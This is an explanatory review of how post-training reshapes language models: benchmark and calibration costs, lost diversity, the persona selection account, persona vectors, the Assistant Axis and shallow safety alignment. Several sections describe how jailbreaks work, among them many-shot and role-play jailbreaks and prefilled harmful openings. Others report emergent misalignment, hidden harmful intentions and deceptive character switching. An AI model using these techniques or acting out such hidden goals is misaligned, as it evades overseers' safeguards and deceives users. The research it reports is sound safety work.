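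The scores below are for the models with 175 billion weights, which were given worked examples in the prompt. DROP is another reading test, which requires some arithmetic, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with pre-training term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

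Without worked examples, the recovery was less complete. The SQuADv2 score fell from 64.30 to 43.68 and recovered to 59.85, while the DROP score fell from 27.53 to 13.08 and recovered only to 15.23.

This is the clearest case of both objectives acting on the weights at once, and they were largely compatible. Contractors liked the model's replies about as much with the term as without it. Most of the lost skill was therefore a side effect, since the network could keep much of it and still write the replies people preferred.

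A stronger KL penalty didn't work as well as the pre-training term. On a 1.3-billion-weight model, Ouyang and colleagues measured the penalty from GPT-3 itself and raised $\beta$ a hundredfold, to 2.0. The test scores never fully recovered, and the reward fell considerably, probably because the pre-training term, unlike the penalty, covers text that the RL prompts leave out. But even with the pre-training term, when they trained the small model for twice as long, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

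### Ordinary text and benchmarks in recent studies

Researchers usually report loss on ordinary text as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compared two 7-billion-parameter base models with their post-trained versions. Perplexity was more than 4 points higher for Llama 2's chat version and nearly 3 points higher for a version of OLMo trained with DPO. If a base model had a perplexity of 10, a rise to 14 would add 0.34 nats to the average loss per token.

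Post-trained models predicted some kinds of text better, despite the average result. *BehaviorBox* also searched for kinds of text that one model predicted better than the other. It found 26 for the Llama pair, and the chat model was better on 17 of them, including several features of narrative style and web markup. The base model better predicted source attributions and archival formatting. In both families, the post-trained model better predicted conversational phrases.

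Overconfidence may explain how a model can do better on more kinds of text and still have a higher loss, since a few confident mistakes can outweigh many small improvements. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that RLHF models put nearly all of the next-token probability on a single token, more so than base models do. Raising the probability of the correct token from 0.8 to 0.99 lowers the loss by only 0.21 nats, but reducing it from 0.2 to 0.02 raises the loss by 2.3 nats.

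The alignment tax is still measurable on benchmarks in smaller models. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the preference data Bai and colleagues released. The model's average over five tests fell from 76.86 to 71.51, with the largest losses in following precise instructions (80.55 to 70.68) and grade-school mathematics (84.91 to 76.27). Its alignment score rose from 61.64 to 65.40. Training on a random subset of the data produced 84% of the alignment gain and 39% of the loss in test average. The starting model had already been post-trained, so some of the ability it lost, particularly in following instructions, probably came from post-training rather than pre-training.

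How much alignment reduces performance also depends on the model and the skill. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) used a method with an adjustable alignment strength, $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 cut a Qwen2.5 7B model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 82.22 to 65.50, but its MMLU score only from 71.39 to 69.31. A Llama 3.1 8B model lost about two points on GSM8K and nothing on MMLU. The paper describes the overall decline in reasoning as slight, which is hard to reconcile with Qwen's 17-point drop on GSM8K.

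Moving the alignment work into pre-training doesn't entirely avoid the loss in benchmark performance either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which changed how the pre-training text portrayed AI behaviour, reports average scores 2 to 4 percentage points lower.

### Calibration

Pre-training rewards calibration directly. Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for the rest. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, its average loss is $-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. If RL then gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1$.

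A KL penalty reduces this effect but does not remove it. A's average reward is 0.4 higher than B's, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy multiplies A's odds by $e^4$, from 2.3 to about 127. The model's accuracy rises from 58% to almost 70%, but its confidence in A rises to 99%. The two objectives therefore favour different outputs for these questions.

However, the disagreement comes from the choice of reward, which developers can change. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained three small models with several rewards. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence. Rewards that used the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), gave good calibration. In the example above, a confidence of 0.7 gives the best Brier score and the lowest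 pre-training loss. The training results held across models and datasets, except for one model that often broke the required answer format on a set of hard mathematics problems.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also attributes the loss of calibration to the training objective. SFT's next-token loss rewards accurate probabilities. On Qwen3-4B, SFT reduced calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.163 to 0.034, whereas GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. The paper proposes restoring calibration after RL with a further round of SFT on the model's own outputs.

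Reward models can add to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that they often favour confident responses, whether or not those responses are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. It concludes that standard training will keep damaging calibration until developers measure it.

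Post-training doesn't always push confidence upwards. When Scale AI tested OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, on GSM8K, the model was right 96.9% of the time but its stated confidence averaged only 90%.

### Diversity

Early users of ChatGPT noticed that it seemed to know only a handful of jokes, an observation that *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* starts from. A detailed recent study found that the largest losses of diversity came before RL, though many people had blamed RL because maximising a reward favours the best output over a spread of good ones.

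*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 through three versions of post-training. Olmo 3 Think learned by SFT from about 2.3 million examples of reasoning by two other models. Olmo 3 Instruct started from Think's SFT stage, then trained on examples from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from pre-training to RL. For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers sampled 16 outputs and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

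| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which also trains the model to predict the next token. So the conflict in these models was mainly between the broad text used in pretraining and the narrower text used in SFT, and less between predicting text and earning reward.

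The study doesn't rule out that RLHF reduces diversity, because Olmo's RL stage used no KL penalty and relied heavily on automatic checks, unlike the training that Kirk and colleagues examined. RL-Zero also kept its diversity partly because training changed the model little. Its versions got between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems right on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

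Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, and losing those is no drawback, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct outputs only. Less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 57–64% in mathematics and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

The conflict is clearest in creative writing, where training has no wrong answers to remove. By one measure, 16 stories from the base model were equivalent to 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for 16 stories from Think or Instruct. Yet an AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Next-token training rewards a model for covering the whole range of stories that people write, while a rater who sees one story at a time rewards only the quality of that story.

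Larger models lose diversity too. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base and post-trained models on stories beginning "Once upon a time", using Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion weights and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion. The post-trained models' stories were much less varied than the base models', and in general, the larger the post-trained model, the less varied its stories. The main exception was that variety stayed roughly constant with size when Llama models were asked for several stories at once. Bai and colleagues' finding that larger models avoid a loss in benchmark performance therefore doesn't extend to diversity.

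### Why the conflict is limited

Despite these losses, post-trained models keep most of what they learned in pre-training. One reason is that base models already assign some probability to good answers. The base Olmo 3 got 56% of GSM8K problems right on the first try, but it solved at least 94% within 16 tries. Going from 56% to Think's 93% mostly means giving correct answers more often. If the relative probabilities among correct answers, and among wrong ones, stay the same, this change requires a KL divergence of only 0.34 nats.

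RL can work even when good answers are fairly rare in the training text. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained a small Llama base model on GSM8K solutions, only 5% of which spelled out their reasoning. With next-token training, accuracy levelled off below the study's baseline. When training switched to GRPO, the model quickly reached the baseline and its answers grew longer.

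The other reason is that preference training needs to change only a small part of what the model predicts. Developers mark the assistant's turns with special formatting that rarely occurs in ordinary documents. Suppose one token in a thousand of the pre-training text came from passages resembling these turns, and post-training raised the loss there by 2 nats per token. If nothing else changed, the average loss on the pre-training text would rise by only 0.002 nats. A network that could perfectly distinguish chats from ordinary documents could refuse a dangerous request in a chat and still predict a crime novel as well as before.

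Real networks don't perfectly separate the two kinds of text, as the higher perplexity on ordinary text shows. But InstructGPT's results suggest that networks can separate them fairly well if training includes both.

### When people rarely write the good answer

Neither reason helps much when people seldom write the answer that developers want. TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, has many such questions. A base model that predicts human text well will often repeat the misconception. OpenAI found that the base GPT-4 was only slightly better on this test than GPT-3.5, and that RLHF then greatly improved GPT-4's score.

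In the InstructGPT results, the two objectives conflict on the same questions. The figures below are the shares of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative under a standard question-and-answer prompt.

| Model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with pre-training term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19% | 52% | 29% |
| 6 billion | 19% | 57% | 46% |
| 175 billion | 25% | 75% | 69% |

The term that restored reading and translation removed almost three-quarters of the smallest model's gain in truthfulness, and about an eighth of the largest model's. A plausible explanation is that the pre-training text contains the misconceptions, and that a larger network is better at distinguishing what people often write from what the assistant should answer. But the term had a large effect even on the largest model when an added instruction told it to avoid myths and reply "I have no comment" when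 unsure. Its share of true answers fell from 94% without the term to 61% with it.

Rare answers cause a different problem when RL has to find them by sampling. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics tests. The models often improved on problems that the base model already solved, but got worse on problems it seldom solved. RL has few correct answers to reinforce on those harder problems, while training on the other problems still changes how the model answers them. Developers then have to supply good answers through SFT before RL can reinforce them. If the SFT examples are too narrow, they can make the model's answers less diverse, as happened with Olmo 3 Think.

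## How the base model's characters become the Assistant

If a model learned a separate response to each training prompt, a refusal learned in short English chats would be unlikely to carry over to a request made in Welsh or halfway through a long coding task.

The most developed account of why trained behaviour often carries over beyond the training examples is the persona selection model, which Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic set out in February 2026. On this account, pre-training teaches a network to write many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A training example that changes one reply also changes the model's representation of the character replying, which affects the Assistant's other replies.

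### Characters learned from text

Predicting what someone in a story will do next requires some representation of what that person knows and wants. In an example from Anthropic, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's completion, David gives her a lukewarm reference. Predicting forum threads, speeches and interviews takes the same skill, so a network that does this well has learned to write in many voices, including those of fictional robots and real chatbots.

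The idea predates its name. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that models trained on human text learn to model the agents who produced it, so a prompt conditions the model on a particular agent. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described a model in conversation as playing the role of an agent that the prompt specifies. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarises both arguments and adds that Shanahan's group attributed much of a model's apparent goal-directedness to the role it plays. Anthropic also credits the pseudonymous writers janus, who described language models as simulators in 2022, and nostalgebraist, who wrote about the subject in 2025.

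Some odd behaviour suggests that the Assistant, too, draws on characters the base model learned in pre-training, rather than being built from scratch in post-training. A Claude model that ran a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When Anthropic's researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. It's hard to see what in post-training would reward either reply, and both have obvious sources in the pre-training text.

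### Training examples as evidence

The account treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant. Characters who would probably give the reply in the example become more likely, and characters who probably wouldn't become less likely:

$$P(c \mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_n,y_n) \;\propto\; P(c)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

Here $c$ is a character, $P(c)$ is its probability before training, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the prompt and reply in example $i$. The Bayesian reading of RLHF applied the same rule to the possible replies to one prompt. Applying it to characters also helps explain replies to prompts that never appeared in training, because a character has some reply to every prompt.

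Suppose that in the examples, a user asks for ordinary code and the Assistant adds a security hole without mentioning it. The Assistant might be a careful programmer, who would do this 0.1% of the time, a careless one (10%), or a malicious one (50%). These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Character | Start | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.979 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
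| Careless | 0.020 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Malicious | 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

The malicious programmer would also give bad medical advice, so training on code alone makes bad medical advice more likely.

This formula is a simplification, because a real network doesn't keep a list of characters to apply it to. Gradient steps change weights that all the characters share, and the size of the steps depends on settings such as the learning rate. Anthropic thinks the evidence doesn't fully support the strict version of the idea, in which fine-tuning only conditions the base model's predictions.

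Plain statements can serve as evidence too. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although this training had included no examples of German replies.

Post-training leaves the model with a range of possible Assistants, and the conversation provides further evidence about which one is speaking. Anthropic explains many-shot jailbreaks this way. These prompts contain a long run of exchanges in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests, which is overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies. The model therefore stops refusing, even though its weights have not changed.

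### Emergent misalignment and inoculation

The example with insecure code follows a real experiment from 2025, in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is usually partial. Openly malicious answers become more common but remain quite rare. RL that rewards cheating can have a similar effect.

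The same group found that a model's character can change broadly without becoming malicious. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Someone who used those names probably lived when the country had that many states.

Anthropic proposed its account after these results, so it might have fitted the opposite results just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if the models had stayed friendly, a defender of the account could have said that they had merely become careless programmers. But the account does predict that malicious behaviour will rise compared with the original model, as Betley and colleagues found. In the table, carelessness is four times as likely as malice after one example, but the probability of malice still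 rises from one in a thousand to about one in seven. The account doesn't predict how large the rise will be, because nobody has measured the probabilities that would go into the formula.

Inoculation prompting is a sharper test because it keeps the bad replies and changes only what they imply. Wichers et al. and Tan et al. each described the method in 2025. If the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. All three programmers in the table would write insecure code on request about equally often, so the examples don't distinguish between them and their probabilities don't change. Anthropic compares this to a child who learns to bully if praised for real bullying, but not if praised for playing a bully in a school play. If emergent misalignment came only from practice at writing harmful code, the wording of the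 request shouldn't matter so much.

### Traits as directions inside the network

As a model processes text, each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can compute a persona vector for a trait by averaging the activations over replies that show the trait and subtracting the average over replies that don't. Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

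Chen and colleagues found such vectors in 2025 for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The same vectors accounted for changes from prompts and from fine-tuning, as one would expect if prompting and fine-tuning both shift the model between characters it already has.

Wang and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The "toxic persona" feature, which controlled the misbehaviour most strongly, was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. Steering with it could increase or decrease a model's misalignment. Training on bad examples had therefore strengthened a feature that the network already used for villains.

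Other studies trace these representations back to pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from early checkpoints of a base model and found that they still steered the finished assistant. Post-training mostly changed how strongly the traits showed, and most of the suppression of these traits happened during DPO. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could detect emotion as accurately from a base model's activations as from its instruction-tuned version's, although the tuning had rearranged the representations.

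However, post-training seems to give one character, the Assistant, a special position. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), post-trained models, unlike base models, can recognise when they are generating text themselves. The paper argues that they are actually recognising the Assistant, which they use as a standard for comparison even when playing other characters. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes post-training as shifting weight towards the Assistant while leaving the other characters available.

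This kind of evidence may make the account look better supported than it is. Anthropic warns that representations left over from pre-training could be easier to interpret than ones that post-training creates. If so, researchers would find mostly representations from pre-training, regardless of how common each kind actually is.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, located the Assistant among hundreds of other characters in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost, under five different instructions. An AI judge discarded replies that didn't play the role. They then averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a vector for each role.

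These vectors varied most along a direction that was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters lay towards one end, and consultants, reviewers and analysts towards the other. The default Assistant was close to the extreme on the consultants' side. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average for the other roles.

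Steering along this axis changed who the model appeared to be. When the researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba's lab in China had developed it. After they steered it away from the Assistant end, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

When prompts told a model to play someone who would comply with harmful requests, it gave harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests alone. Steering the model along the axis towards the Assistant greatly reduced the harmful replies. The model usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, such as recommending a boycott instead of vandalism.

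To find out whether post-training had created the axis, Lu and colleagues extracted it from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models as they continued phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious purpose. The direction was therefore already associated with helpful human professionals before post-training. It apparently acquired other associations later, including being an AI.

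This helps explain why the behaviour persists across situations. If training strengthens a helpful professional's way of behaving, the behaviour should appear wherever the model writes as that character, including on topics that no training example covered. It should also weaken when the conversation leads the model to write as a different character.

### Drift in conversation

Lu and colleagues tested this with conversations of up to 15 turns, in which another AI model played the user. The models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when helping with coding and writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, without any attempt to jailbreak them. They moved most after messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability, asked for a particular authorial voice, or pressed the model to describe its own experience. Lu and colleagues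 call this persona drift.

The position of each reply depended mostly on the message just before it, rather than on the gradual slide that "drift" suggests. The content of that message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Long emotional conversations may take a model far from the Assistant largely because the user keeps sending the kind of message that moves it there.

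In a separate test, a model played a role for one turn and then received a harmful question. The further its first reply lay from the Assistant end, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Harmful answers very rarely followed replies near the Assistant end. But distance didn't guarantee harm, and demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

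The researchers could reduce the harm without retraining the model, using a method they call activation capping. It sets a minimum for how Assistant-like the activations may be:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation at a layer, $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far $h$ points along it, and $\tau$ is the minimum allowed measurement. If $\tau$ is 5, the formula adds $2v$ to an activation that measures 3, raising it to 5, and leaves one that measures 7 unchanged. Capping several layers at once cut harmful replies to the role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one conversation, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it treated the user's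 statements as signs of serious distress.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the Assistant. Their evidence comes from simulated users and from models well below the frontier, none of which used the long reasoning that is now common, so current products could drift considerably more or less. The intervention's success is good evidence that the axis helps cause the behaviour.

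### Two tests of the account

If the Assistant comes from characters in the base model, the base model should be able to recognise how a given kind of Assistant writes. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tested this on Olmo 3 7B. A hidden instruction told the post-trained model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful, harmless and honest, because the situation gave it no opportunity to do harm. The model then answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after receiving too much change from a cashier. Amram removed every answer that an AI judge found harmful or could distinguish from an ordinary assistant's.

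The base model scored each remaining answer twice, once after a description of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user and once after a neutral description. Amram added up the differences between the two log probabilities over 30 answers. The total was higher for a set of 30 from the model with the secret instruction than for a set from the model without it 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Amram instead showed the two instructions to the post-trained model and asked which one had produced the answers, the equivalent figure was 36%, and for GPT-4.1 it was 48%.

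The result supports the account because the base model's probabilities reflect the description even though nothing in the answers looks sinister to a reader. But when the models wrote sequences of numbers instead of advice, the base model's probabilities didn't distinguish a secret wish to harm from a secret wish for friendship. The hidden trait also came from an instruction, not from training. The experiment therefore shows that the two versions of the model link a character's description to its writing in similar ways, but it doesn't show that the Assistant's own traits came from pre-training.

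*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports results that fit the account less well. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving each other advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character is insulted and then starts giving subtly harmful advice. After this training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. When none of the training stories included such sabotage, the figure for rude users was 0.9%.

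Another experiment, on Kimi-K2.6, mixed stories about helpful characters with stories about dismissive ones. When they heard the word "don't", the helpful characters began to talk about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The Assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. When it was instructed to be dismissive, it picked up the dismissive characters' habit more often than the helpful characters'. Less obvious resemblances also mattered. GPT-4.1 adopted the habits of characters with mugs or sweatshirts from elite universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for otherwise identical characters with merchandise from other universities.

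These stories were about humans and gave no direct evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. There is also no familiar type of person who talks about bees when told not to do something, so it's hard to say which existing character the training could have selected. *Story Imprinting* proposes instead that the network learns to associate a behaviour with an internal state, and then shows the behaviour in any conversation that produces a similar state. Like Anthropic's explanation, this one still requires the Assistant and human characters to share representations. But it suggests that training can attach a new habit to a character without changing the rest much. Training could presumably attach a good habit this way, or a bad one that ordinary testing would miss.

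### Text outside the Assistant's turns

A post-trained model can still write text that doesn't involve the Assistant. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, the model treated the request as text inside a programmer's notebook file and continued with the closing brackets and technical settings such a file would contain. A base model might have done much the same. If post-training had given the network a goal that it pursued everywhere, we would expect some sign of it in this output.

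The Assistant's preferences do appear in some places where it isn't speaking. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a user flips a coin to decide the Assistant's next task. Heads means working out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water as effectively as possible. The text stops just before the user gives the result, so the model has to continue the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

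Anthropic repeated this with 50 combinations of liked and disliked tasks, swapping which side of the coin led to which task. The post-trained model consistently favoured the side that led to its preferred task, while its base model stayed near 50%. If the post-trained model were still a pure predictor and only its picture of the Assistant had changed, it should not favour either side of a user's coin. Similarly, when a document with no chat formatting began to list steps for making anthrax, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject.

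This is partly good for persistence, because some harmlessness extends beyond the character that training targeted. It also means that a description of the Assistant can't fully describe the model.

### What else may be there

People disagree about what, if anything, lies behind the character. Anthropic discusses several possibilities and doesn't settle on one.

The most worrying view is that the network is itself an agent and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. A popular picture shows it as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, holding up a friendly mask. In a February 2023 version that the RLHF Book reproduces, the monster stands for pre-training, a small human face for SFT, and a smiley on a stick for RLHF. On this view, the coin flips come out as they do because the network has acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's. In some unfamiliar situation, it might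 stop playing the Assistant and pursue different ones. The notebook file counts against the strongest form of this view, but one case in which the network showed no goals of its own can't rule out goals that appear only rarely.

The view at the opposite extreme is that the network is a neutral simulator, like an operating system on which the Assistant runs, and that all the goals belong to characters. Supporters can explain the coin flips as leakage, meaning that the Assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes, including the user's lines. If they are right, making the model safe would mostly mean making the character safe.

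An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing characters. Anthropic gives the example of a model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob, who can truthfully deny knowing, whenever the Olympics come up. With the switch, the system as a whole would be deceptive although no character in it was, and a test for signs of lying might find nothing. Similarly, a mechanism trained to keep users engaged could pick whichever character most engaged each user, even if none of the characters cared about engagement.

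Anthropic has two main reasons for thinking that characters explain most of what current models do. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the base model already has, which would make a new kind of agent less likely to form. Second, the base model's existing characters can do well in post-training, which consists almost entirely of conversations that a helpful, knowledgeable person could have had. Training tends to reuse what is already in the network, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

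### Whether the account survives more RL

Both reasons weaken as the amount of RL increases. Networks that start from random weights can learn chess and Go through RL alone, so RL can certainly produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't draw on human characters. It is unclear how much this happens in language models. Anthropic cites one study in which models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pre-training text, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Anthropic expects much larger post-training runs to give agency of this kind more opportunity to develop. It hadn't noticed its account becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training expanded substantially, but thinks the account could become much less useful.

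*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the account as roughly true of today's models but argues that it will fail for superintelligent ones. No pre-training text shows how a kind and superintelligent being behaves, because none has existed. If developers use RL on mathematics and programming to push a model far beyond human ability, the model will have to extrapolate the Assistant's values to situations that none of its characters ever faced. People might extend their values by learning and reflecting, but RL on tests is a very different process, and the essay argues that there is no reason to expect the same result from it.

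One reader replied that the Assistant wouldn't need an example of a superintelligence to imitate, because its motives would already be in place from earlier training and would mostly persist as its abilities grew. This reader thought the greater danger was a character that had only pretended to be good and would stop pretending once it had enough power. Another reader pointed out that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no example to follow either.

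The reply seems right that a missing example needn't cause a sudden change of character. But it depends on the motives surviving a long period of training on other things, which the persona selection model doesn't guarantee. Each new reward is further evidence about the Assistant's character. Correct solutions to mathematics problems fit an honest character and a dishonest one about equally well, so rewarding them should have little effect on the Assistant's honesty, but rewards for passing tests by cheating are evidence for the dishonest character.

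## Where the change sits inside the network

How well a trained trait survives later rewards depends partly on how the network stores it. Researchers have studied this storage by comparing models' output probabilities, weights and activations before and after post-training. They usually found less change than the difference in behaviour would suggest, though later work has corrected some of the early estimates.

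### Which tokens change

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a good assistant by fine-tuning it on only 1,000 example responses. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge comes from pre-training and that alignment training mainly teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use when answering users.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis token by token. An aligned model answered 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same prompt and the reply so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the aligned model had chosen. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, that token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Two other pairs,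 whose aligned versions had been through SFT but not RLHF, gave similar results.

The tokens that the base model ranked low were mostly related to style, such as "However" and "Here", or to safety, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Few were factual. For example, in a reply about a dog breed, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and the details of the dog's weight and length.

Counting tokens understates the difference in behaviour because the base model was always continuing the aligned model's text. If the mismatched tokens (22.3%) were spread evenly, a base model writing on its own would first depart from the aligned model's reply at about the fourth or fifth token. It would probably depart sooner, since Lin and colleagues found that the two models differ most at the beginning of a reply. After that, the two replies could differ entirely.

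Lin and colleagues also got good replies from base models without changing any weights, by giving them general instructions and three carefully written example answers. In their evaluation, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat. This is good evidence that the knowledge was already in the base models, at least for chat models of 2023. But "superficial" is a misleading word for the safety tokens, since a single "cannot" can decide whether the model helps with a crime.

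### A few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the aligned and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 answer 330 harmful requests, then computed the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token probabilities at each token of each answer. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Safety training had made the models unlikely to begin a harmful answer, but had done little to stop them from continuing one.

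Even without safety training, a model rarely gives a harmful answer once its reply begins with a refusal. The base Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when its reply was made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base Gemma, the same words reduced the figure from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had already learned in pre-training that text beginning with an apology and a refusal seldom goes on to comply. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by making such openings likely.

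The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose training cuts the probability of the opening from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest at 0.9. The probability of a harmful reply then falls from 0.45 to 0.0009, and the model does well on an ordinary safety test. But if something other than the model supplies the opening, the model still continues harmfully 90% of the time.

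Neither SFT nor RLHF normally corrects this. The example responses written for SFT don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse mid-sentence. In RLHF, a model that reliably refuses from the first word hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to penalise what follows one.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on what they call safety recovery examples, in which the reply starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. They used 256 harmful requests. Half the time the training reply was an ordinary refusal, and half the time the refusal came after between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also included harmless requests with the model's original responses, so that it would keep answering those as before. The table shows how often the model gave a harmful reply when the researchers supplied the beginning of one.

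| Harmful tokens supplied | Original model | After recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, as intended. The model did slightly worse on a test of general helpfulness, where its replies beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before.

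More recent results suggest that the training method affects how far into a response the change extends. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a version of DPO that trained in stages.

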